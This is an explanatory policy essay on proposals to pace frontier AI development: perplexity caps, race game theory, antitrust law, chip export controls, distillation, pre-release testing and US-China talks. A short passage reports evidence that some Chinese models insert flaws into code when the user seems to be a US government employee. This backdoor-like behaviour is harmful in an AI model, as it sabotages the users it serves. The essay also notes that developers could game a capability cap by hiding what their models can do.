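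Companies split text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Suppose OpenAI used 1.3 tokens per word and Anthropic used 1.6. An OpenAI model with a log-perplexity of 0.70 per token would have 0.70 × 1.3 = 0.91 per word. An Anthropic model that predicted text equally well would also have 0.91 per word, but only 0.91 / 1.6 = 0.57 per token. The Anthropic model would seem to be far past the limit even though it was no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic does use many more tokens per word than OpenAI.

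Perplexity can be compared across models by measuring every model on the same text and averaging the loss per word or character. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could set up such a test without much trouble. They worry more about cheating. A model's perplexity is infinite if it gives zero probability to even one token in the test text. A company could therefore train a very capable model never to use the letter Z, and its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter. An auditor would notice that trick, but a company could also change its training objective or data in ways that are harder to classify as cheating. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities that its developer had hidden.

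The cap also doesn't restrict post-training. Ivanov's study of open-weight models suggests that progress could continue at about half speed, and Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

For open-weight models, the cap's most important side effect is that the leaders could keep discovering better pretraining methods without being allowed to use them. If somebody leaked or stole the accumulated methods, developers who had not adopted the cap could use them at once. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well. They still support the cap as it stands, provided a reasonable third party enforces it, but Pachocki did not propose such an enforcer.

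Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing its own record of pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the measure as a research tool but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The two companies have exchanged data that AI developers rarely share, but they have not agreed on a cap.

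### Why each developer is tempted to carry on

A table of payoffs shows why good intentions may not be enough for a voluntary slowdown to hold. Two leading developers, A and B, each decide whether to hold back or race. The table uses invented numbers to give the value of each outcome, first to A and then to B.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

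If developer B holds back, developer A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Developers do not choose only once, however. Suppose they choose again and again, and that if either races, both race from then on. A developer that breaks the agreement gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. If a payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, keeping the agreement pays when

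3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ / (1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/3.

The threat of punishment deters less the longer a breach can go unnoticed. If a company could hide a training run for a year, the punishment would be a year away. This is the practical case for embedded evaluators, who would notice breaches sooner.

Developers may also fear the technology itself. If racing alone is so dangerous that it brings a developer a payoff of only 2, holding back becomes the best response to a competitor that holds back. Racing is still the best response to a competitor that races, so each developer needs to trust the other to hold back. Some of the companies' behaviour fits this version better. Anthropic postponed a pretraining run without any promise from OpenAI, which it probably wouldn't have done if racing were always the better choice. But the delay was only six weeks, so it shows little about whether a developer would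 hold back for longer.

An outsider who never signs makes an agreement harder to keep. Suppose A and B each lose *x* points when they both hold back, because an open-weight developer gains on them. Holding back together is now worth 3 − x, and the condition for keeping the agreement becomes δ ≥ (1 + x) / 3. If *x* is 1, the next round has to be worth at least two thirds as much as the present one, compared with one third without the outsider. If *x* is more than 2, both developers prefer racing to holding back together, so even perfect inspection would not sustain the agreement.

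### How an outsider changes the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models this kind of contest as a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

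A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival wins without one, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's skill, and that the leader is ahead of its closest rival by Δ. The rival can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − e)s. It stays behind as long as

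(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of at most Δ / e, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead and e is how much it minds losing to its rival. It can be as careful as it likes if its lead is long and it doesn't much mind losing, but it can't take any precautions if the two are level.

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous, because the two best teams are likely to be closer in skill. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. But when enmity is very low and each team knows only its own skill, more teams reduce the danger slightly, because the winner tends to be more skilled and can be more cautious without losing.

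Surprisingly, the chance of disaster in the same example falls to 50% with two teams and 80% with five if no team knows anybody's skill, including its own. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team an extra reason to cut corners.

In the formula, Δ is 0 if Anthropic and OpenAI are level, so the safety level each can sustain is also 0. If they agree to act as one team, Δ becomes their lead over the best outsider. If that lead is 0.3 and enmity towards the outsider is 0.6, the safety level they can sustain rises to 0.5, but it drops to 0.25 if the outsider halves the gap while they are being careful. An agreement therefore lets the leaders trade their lead for safety, but it lasts only until the lead is gone. Amodei estimates that American models are usually 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the pause of a year or two he hopes for would use up the whole lead unless Chinese developers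 slowed down too.

The model leaves out some things that matter for open-weight AI. It has a single winner, and whatever the losers build later does no harm. That is reasonable for AI that rapidly improves itself, but not for a capable system that criminals can download six months after the leaders first built one. Each developer's skill is also fixed in the model, whereas real followers learn from the leaders and slow down somewhat when the leaders stop.

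### Checking on competitors

Information may tempt a rival to cut corners, but a partner also needs it to check whether the other side is keeping the agreement, a use the race model leaves out. OpenAI accepted this trade-off when it published its perplexity record. Pachocki conceded that the record gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures justified the disclosure (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

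Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee Anthropic's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The division of computing power would be the most direct evidence of a slowdown that moves chips from research to customers. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations monitor these figures from inside the company.

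METR's October assessment of Anthropic shows how far such access currently goes. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, and said its redactions were meant to keep out details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

The company's reason makes sense, since the details that would convince a competitor could also help it catch up. Embedded evaluators avoid this problem if OpenAI is willing to trust what METR reports about Anthropic, and Anthropic is willing to trust what METR reports about OpenAI. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, although bank supervisors have legal authority to be there and the evaluators need the AI company's invitation.

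Companies also have to agree on what to check. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has explained to employees three pacing proposals the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The article predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

### Antitrust law

Even competitors that want to slow down together may not be legally free to agree to it. US antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement to train more slowly closely resembles an agreement to offer customers less. Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

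The first lawsuit came in less than a week, on 18 September, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

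Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for shared tests and safety standards. It would be less reassuring to companies that wanted to agree on a training speed, because a private plaintiff could still sue them.

This may be one reason the companies have acted separately. Kaplan describes the perplexity cap as something each lab could adopt on its own, and Anthropic announced its training delay as its own decision. A company that slows down alone avoids making an agreement that a court could strike down, but it has no assurance that others will follow.

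### What open-weight developers want

Most open-weight developers that have taken a public position have defended their right to publish weights and said less about speed. On 24 July, four days before the employees' letter, 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, signed "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which Microsoft organised. According to Willison, they argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because outsiders cannot see when those models fail or when somebody has broken into them. They also defended distillation as a widely used technique.

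Kimi K3's release prompted the letter, and Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign it, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Google and OpenAI both signed, and their leaders still backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September.

Nvidia's position is harder to determine. Huang spoke against slowing down, then signed the White House accord less than three weeks later. Both choices suit a company that sells chips to everybody, because a slowdown in training might reduce demand for chips and audits do not. Amazon signed the letter defending open weights but not the accord, and published its Ergo model two months later.

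In China, Z.ai's Jie Tang has argued for keeping frontier capability open, which is hard to reconcile with a limit that only a few closed developers control. Parekh's summary of the reaction to Amodei's September essay is that Beijing declined its proposal. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the accord, and what they do with their models is a better guide to their intentions than any statement. Moonshot reduced the hacking material in Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, apparently out of caution, and Alibaba did not release the weights of its newest flagship, apparently for business reasons. Neither decision slowed the company's training.

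These companies would gain little by joining. A follower with a tenth of the leaders' computing power benefits when the leaders slow down, and would lose that benefit if it slowed down too. Its interests would change once it caught up, because it would then have its own lead to protect and fewer models to learn from. But by then the leaders would no longer have the lead that had allowed them to slow down.

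### Is slowing down worthwhile if others carry on?

Many critics reject a voluntary slowdown because some developers would stay outside it. Leavy (2026) makes this objection in the headline of *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The leaders would immediately lose revenue and some of their lead, while any company outside the slowdown could publish an equally capable model that nobody could take back. Defenders would meanwhile have weaker models than they could have had. The argument holds if open-weight developers make nearly all their progress independently. If half of that progress depends on the leaders, though, a complete stop by the leaders would delay the next level of capability by five months or more. The objection therefore depends on evidence that followers can progress alone, and that evidence is thin.

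It also assumes that the danger lies in the spread of capabilities. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that the danger lies in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems until nobody can contain them. Open-weight models are not yet good enough to start this process, and the companies that make them lack the computing power to carry it through. Only a few leading developers could, so slowing them down would be worthwhile even if every open-weight developer carried on at full speed. danielms works at a company that serves open-weight models and so has an interest in directing attention away from them, but that doesn't affect whether the point about computing power is correct.

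On this view, an outsider a few months behind limits how much time a slowdown can provide. Followers would eventually reach the level at which self-improvement becomes possible, and the value of the leaders' restraint would depend on what people had learned about controlling such systems by then. danielms does not expect the companies to restrain themselves and wants governments to force them to.

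In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) doubts the premise of a slowdown, arguing that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies every concern and that the main risks people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on schedule. Lambert also considers exaggeration harmful, since those earlier warnings put the future of open models in doubt. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is a reason not to be complacent about the pace, but it is not evidence that the result will be uncontrollable, which is the claim Lambert finds closest to religion.

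### Do careful leaders draw others after them?

Amodei's theory of how restraint spreads, which he calls a "race to the top", is more hopeful. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

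Events since September give this some support. Seventeen days after Amodei called for outside evaluators, six companies accepted outside auditors in the White House accord, including one whose chief executive had opposed a slowdown. OpenAI published its perplexity record in November, and Anthropic followed within weeks. But these were steps towards openness, which burdens a company far less than delay does. No competitor has yet matched Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run in which nothing had gone wrong.

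In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic draws competitors into a race on speed as well as one on precautions, because they copy both. Amodei admits that being in front gives a company more influence over the others but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place.

The mechanism is also weakest among the developers of the strongest open-weight models. A recruit who chooses Anthropic over OpenAI puts no pressure on Moonshot or DeepSeek, which hire mostly from a different pool of people and sell to customers Anthropic does not serve. Open-weight developers have adopted some precautions, such as Thinking Machines' week of outside testing before it published Inkling 2 Small's weights. But those precautions concern what they release, and slowing down would be a much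 bigger commitment.

### Do the proposals protect incumbents?

The remaining suspicion is that the leaders want rules that keep competitors out. *The real AI doomsday scenario?*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, notes that Amodei warned about open models while leading a company that hoped to go public at a valuation near $1 trillion, and claims that he would put such models in "software jail". The worry is worth taking seriously even if the leaders are sincere, because large companies can absorb audit costs that would cripple a small one, and a slowdown agreed among leaders would spare them the expense of racing each other.

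In July, Amodei said he had "never advocated" for a ban on open-weight models, Axios reported. He argued on X that Anthropic designs its proposals to burden the largest companies most. California's SB 53, an AI safety law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Slowing only the best models would likewise hurt Anthropic's business and help its challengers.

That defence works well for pacing, since slowing only the leaders plainly favours everyone else, but less well for the rest of Anthropic's programme. Quartz (2026) reports that Amodei also wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with exemptions for less capable models from start-ups and universities. Anthropic also calls for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Neither measure would affect a developer that stays far behind, but both would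 begin to constrain an open-weight developer as it approached the frontier and became a serious competitor and, if the safety concerns are right, a serious risk.

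## What could slow the developers who do not join?

Governments can slow developers who do not join a slowdown, but most of the available measures limit who can use a model rather than how fast a company can build one. Export controls on chips are the main exception, and companies partly evade them. Blocking distillation would make following the leaders slower and more expensive. Release rules and bans have little effect outside the countries that adopt them. An agreement with China could reach the developers of the strongest open-weight models, but so far the two governments have agreed only to hold talks and set up a channel for AI incidents.

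### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia may sell China its H20, a chip from the previous generation, but not its newer Blackwell chips, such as the B300 and GB300. A developer with fewer chips runs fewer experiments, does less reinforcement learning and serves fewer customers, so the controls slow both development and use.

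Moonshot ran out of capacity soon after launching Kimi K3 and put new subscribers on a waiting list. Tom's Hardware reports that the company ran the model on H20s and recommended at least 64 of them to anyone hosting it. Publishing the weights may have eased the shortage, because other companies could then serve the model on their own chips. An open-weight developer can leave much of the serving to others and keep its chips for training, but it gives up revenue by doing so.

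Some Chinese developers have begun to do without American chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese chips. The analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune (2026) that this would have been inconceivable when the controls began. Z.ai has a data centre that runs only on Chinese chips, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*.

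Nvidia's Jensen Huang thinks export controls push China to build its own technology. He and David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, argue that selling advanced chips to China would make companies such as Huawei try less hard to catch up, Deccan Herald reports. Huang has an interest in selling chips, but the argument could still be right over a decade. It is weaker over the year or two that a slowdown might last. A source cited by Tom's Hardware says Chinese chips are a generation or two behind Nvidia's and that buyers wait months for them. Sales from Nvidia would therefore add to Chinese computing power at once, while any effect on Huawei would come later.

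### Smuggled and rented chips

On 22 July 2026, six days after Kimi K3's launch, the White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of getting around the controls. He wrote on X that the company had acquired servers with GB300 chips and used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He published no evidence. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to The Next Web, and neither Moonshot nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately replied to Chiacu.

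There is some support for the claim. Tom's Hardware cites a source who said that Moonshot had trained K3 on Blackwell chips and had got around both Chinese import controls and American export controls. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security told Schwartz, a reporter at The Information, that it was formally investigating whether companies like Moonshot were using advanced American chips. A US official had made a similar claim about DeepSeek in February. But nobody has published proof that Moonshot trained K3 on banned chips.

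Moonshot did respond to a later report about chips inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) says that, according to financing documents Bloomberg had seen, Moonshot agreed in August to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in the western city of Qingyang for about $65 million. The servers' owner, which describes itself as a drone distributor, had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputed the documents, saying it had no business relationship with the owner and had not approved the financing. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot.

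The deal would be small, covering 256 chips at the usual eight per server. Meta used nearly 31 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, so even if each B300 were three times as fast as Meta's chips, these servers would need more than four years to do the same amount of computation.

Bloomberg estimated the rent for a smuggled server at about $2 million, roughly 4.5 times the American rate. A developer that paid this premium on all its computing power would get 22% as much for its money as an American competitor. By Parrack's rule that research speed grows with roughly the square root of computing power, it would do research about half as fast with the same budget. Real companies also have cheaper legal chips, so the true penalty is smaller. But smuggling evidently doesn't cancel the effect of the controls, because smuggled servers are so expensive.

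The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that hundreds of thousands of banned chips have reached China, Stan reports. Chips rented abroad are even harder to police, because they never enter China and the customer receives only the results of the computation. The US government has been trying to find out how Chinese companies rent chips they cannot buy. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power equals about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that the five best-resourced American developers together probably use less than half of it. Many other companies own the rest, and any of them could rent some to a customer who is acting for somebody else.

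### How many chips does a frontier model need?

Export controls work best if training a strong model takes more computing power than a company can smuggle or rent. In December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan cast doubt on that condition. He wrote that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in any one training run, even if it did not limit the pace of its research.

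At the speed Meta achieved with Llama, 10²⁶ operations take about 82 million chip-hours, or 28,000 chips running for four months. That is one in every 700 of the world's AI chips by Epoch AI's count, and far fewer than SemiAnalysis thinks smugglers have brought into China. Export controls cannot reliably keep a well-funded company from getting that many chips.

Export controls can still slow a company's work on deciding what to train. Kaplan called computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The experiments that precede a final run of under 10²⁶ operations may use many times as much computing power as the run itself. A follower that reads the method in a competitor's report can skip most of those experiments. Export controls should therefore slow followers most when the leaders also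 withhold their methods.

Amodei argued in July that China could not build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Kaplan's figures are consistent with this, since overtaking the leaders requires new methods, and finding them takes experiments that need chips. But the figures also suggest that export controls are a poor way to keep followers from reaching a level the leaders have already passed.

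However, Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, and the exceptions may be the ones that matter. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement would still be true if the Mythos and Fable models had used more computing power. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods developed since then could reduce this by a factor of three. If methods improved that much every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3 × 10²⁵ next year and 10²⁵ the year after. Controls would have to keep correspondingly smaller amounts of computing power out of reach.

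### Cutting off the leaders' outputs

Measures against distillation are meant to slow followers, because a developer that cannot train on a stronger model's answers has to find or produce good examples itself. The leading developers can take some of these measures without government involvement.

The first defense against distillation is **account checks**. A company can look at where a customer connects from, how it pays and whether its requests resemble those of other suspicious accounts, and it can demand proof of identity. Distillers respond by spreading their requests over many accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came through about 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each. A programmer using a coding agent can easily make that many requests in a month, so a per-account limit low enough to stop distillers would also block legitimate customers.

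Even accurate checks would flag many innocent people. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers, and its check catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 22,800 distillers and almost 100,000 ordinary users, so about four in five flagged accounts would be innocent. Combining several signals helps, and a company can ask flagged users for more information instead of closing their accounts. But each extra check takes users' time and reduces their privacy, and some innocent users will be unable or unwilling to pass it.

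Anthropic says its October safeguards cut the amount of data that distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. A cut of that size would leave 1.5 to 15 million of the 151 million exchanges it attributed to Alibaba between May and July. The higher figure is close to the total Anthropic complained about in February for three companies combined.

A developer can go further and **limit access** by hiding its model's reasoning, selling its best model only to approved customers, or not releasing the model at all. Hiding the reasoning makes it harder for users to check how the model reached its answer. Approved lists favour large organisations and are likely to leave out students, small companies and people in unsupported countries. Any limit on distillers also affects ordinary customers, because the more useful a model's answers are to customers, the more useful they are for training other models.

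Governments can also impose **sanctions**. In July the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions would be "on the table", as would additions to the Entity List, which names organisations that American suppliers need a licence to sell to. Sanctions could make it harder for a model's developer to raise money and buy equipment. That threat matters to Moonshot, which plans to list its shares in Hong Kong early in 2027. Sanctions would not, however, remove a model that people have already downloaded.

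Sanctions need evidence, and so far little of it is public. Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable, but Fable 5 had been on general sale for only 37 days when Moonshot launched K3. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and writes much like Fable. This fits with distillation but doesn't prove it, since a model could also pick up Claude's name and style from the web or from other models' outputs.

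McGuire doubts that the United States can stop distillation completely. He would instead deny Chinese developers the computing power they need for the parts of training that they cannot copy and for serving the finished model, which would make it hard for them to profit from distillation. If he is right, distillation policy depends largely on chip policy.

A new law could also target distillation. Amodei and the companies that defended open weights in July both favour targeted legal and commercial frameworks, and Kratsios accepts that legitimate distillation is fair, but illegitimate distillation is hard to define. A law against fraudulent accounts would not affect ordinary research, but a court would struggle to enforce it against a company in China. A law against selling any model trained on stolen outputs would be more effective because it could be enforced against American sellers. It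 might also apply to Thinking Machines, which used Kimi K2.5's outputs to begin fine-tuning Inkling, if Moonshot turned out to have trained Kimi on Claude's outputs.

### Why testing has to come before release

Mandatory testing would require a developer to show what a model can do before anyone else gets it. The tests Amodei wants would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks. The rule would delay publication until the tests were finished, or prevent it if the model failed. Training could continue during the tests, so the rule would slow the use of new models but not their development.

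Once a model's weights are public, the developer can no longer fix a problem or withdraw the model, so people can use later tests only to learn what to prepare for.

A test before release also has to cover the ways people could modify the model. Users can strip out safety training, so testers need to measure what the model does without it. They should also try fine-tuning the model on dangerous tasks. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench with post-training alone, and anyone with enough computing power could attempt something similar with a downloaded model. A model that passes could therefore become dangerous after more post-training, so the threshold for passing needs a safety margin.

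The release of Kimi K3 shows that there can be time to test a model before its weights are published. Moonshot launched the model on its own service on 16 July and posted the weights on 27 July. CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment between those dates, but they had only limited access to the model and no legal power to delay the release of the weights. A rule could have given them full access and required Moonshot to wait for the result before posting the weights.

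Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China would therefore have to take part. Otherwise, an unwilling developer could publish its model from a country that does not require testing. Somebody could also leak the weights, as happened with LLaMA in 2023, or post them anonymously. Few commercial developers, however, would want to hide who made their best model.

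In its July letter, the industry argued that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards and that broad access helps defenders. Amodei replied that the opposite is at least as likely. He fears that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a vaccine would take years to develop and distribute. He wants to settle the question by testing each model. Tests can show what an attacker might do, but they are less good at showing whether defenders could respond in time, because that depends on hospitals and software maintainers as much as on the model.

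### Which models the law covers

Legislators need a way to decide which models are capable enough to regulate, and most have chosen training compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 requires developers above that threshold to publish information about a new model when they release it. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework and explain how they assessed catastrophic risks. The law doesn't give the state a veto over release. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California applies the law to affect AI governance around the world.

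If most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, these laws may not cover models at or near the frontier. The table compares the training compute of models from earlier sections with this threshold and a lower one of 10²⁵.

| Model | Operations | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GLM-5 (pretraining only) | 7 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
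| Inkling (pretraining only) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Just | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Not disclosed | No |

None of the open-weight models in the table exceeds 10²⁶. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, might exceed it, but Moonshot has not given a figure that would show whether it does.

The EU's AI Act exempts developers from preparing some technical documentation if they publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of those models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, although protection against theft means little once the weights are public.

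The EU AI Act covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require them to restrict or withdraw a model. Withdrawal would stop European companies from offering the model as a service, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies. A developer can try to avoid the Act by excluding Europeans from its licence, as Meta did with the multimodal models in its Llama 4 family.

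A strong model can easily fall below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. GLM-5's pretraining took 6.8 × 10²⁴, so Z.ai could have used nearly half as much again for post-training without reaching the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as benchmark results or the number of users. But it would have to notice the model and make a decision, and by then the weights might already be public.

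凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has called since June for a US threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) describes a draft federal bill with the same threshold, written by Anthropic and circulating in Congress in October. Sacks thinks some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's statement suggests that figure is too high for most Claude models, but Sacks is right that many companies could reach 10²⁵. A training run of that size would cost about $16 million at $2 per chip-hour and Meta's training speed.

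The same threshold would therefore cover an ordinary start-up but might miss GLM-5. Setting it higher or lower would not solve this, because developers differ widely in how skilfully they use the same amount of computing power.

A rule could use measured capability instead. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Kaplan compares several OpenAI models to show why a measure taken before post-training is not enough. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly identical pretraining loss, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored only 137. A limit based on pretraining loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

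Kaplan argues that capability scores are also harder to game, because a company that makes its model look worse has to either sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors can detect lies. This should hold for open-weight developers too, since they publish high scores to attract users. But the scores are available only when a model is nearly finished, so a rule based on them can delay the model's release but not its training.

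### The July 2026 debate over a ban

Kimi K3's launch led the Trump administration to consider restricting Chinese open-weight models. Most of the officials involved objected to the models' Chinese origin, not to open weights. McGuire said nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models in general. Bessent said the administration supported open-source models but not "IP theft".

McGuire favours restrictions on Chinese models, open or closed, and describes how they might work. The Commerce Department would forbid American businesses from buying model access from Chinese AI companies, and American cloud providers from hosting Chinese models. Export controls would forbid anyone worldwide from running the models on American chips. Individuals would not go to prison for downloading a model.

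His main argument is about security. The United States already bans some Chinese cars and routers, and he thinks Chinese models that write software for American companies are even riskier. He cites evidence that these models are more likely to insert flaws into code when the user appears to be a US government employee. A company could try to remove this behaviour by fine-tuning, but it could not reliably tell from the weights whether it had succeeded.

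The industry letter of 24 July argued that "premature restrictions" would push innovation abroad and leave the field to China. Google and OpenAI signed it that weekend after initially not signing. Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not make anyone safer, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He was more worried that an authoritarian government would build the strongest models and keep them for its army and secret police, which a ban on published models would not prevent.

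The administration defended open-weight models and did not restrict them, but it accused Moonshot of theft. Axios thought this position could support action against Chinese companies without broad limits on open weights. McGuire still expected that within a year the government would ban Chinese models or stop American cloud providers from serving them.

How much a ban would slow Moonshot depends on how much it earns from American customers, which the company has not disclosed. Its large American customers include DoorDash, the food delivery company, which sends simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi because it gets better quality at a lower cost, according to Fortune. A ban would take away Moonshot's American revenue and leave it less to spend on research. But American cloud companies often sell access to published models and owe the developers little or nothing, so some of the loss would fall on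 those companies.

The ban on running Chinese models on American chips would do more, since K3 is too large for an ordinary computer and most of the chips that can run it are American. But the ban would be very hard to enforce, because a cloud provider that rents out chips usually doesn't know which model a customer has loaded. Anyone can also rename or slightly retrain a model whose weights are public. Enforcement would require providers to inspect their customers' work, which many businesses would find unacceptable.

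A ban on Chinese models would also leave American open-weight developers free to continue, and might send them new customers. This suits a government that wants American companies to win, but it does little to address concerns about uncontrolled copies, because American models can't be recalled either once their weights are published.

### Agreement with China

The Chinese government can restrict Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba far more easily than the US government can. Since 2023, it has required many generative AI services to pass a security assessment and be registered before companies offer them to the Chinese public. In 2020, it added recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. It could add the weights of strong models to the same list, and Chinese developers would then need permission to publish them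 abroad.

So far Beijing has used these powers mainly to control content and protect Chinese technology. It also has a reason not to restrict open release, because its companies have gained users around the world with open-weight models. That could change if criminals used one of these models against Chinese hospitals or banks.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington in September 2026. On 25 September the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. China's State Council confirmed both the next day, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises.

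The channel resembles the hotlines that nuclear powers use to prevent misunderstandings. If an AI agent from one country broke into a power company in the other, officials could explain that it was an accident before anyone retaliated. The channel could be very valuable for this, but it does not affect how fast either country trains models or what its companies publish.

Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Within a week of the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He announced the voluntary accord with six American companies at about the same time.

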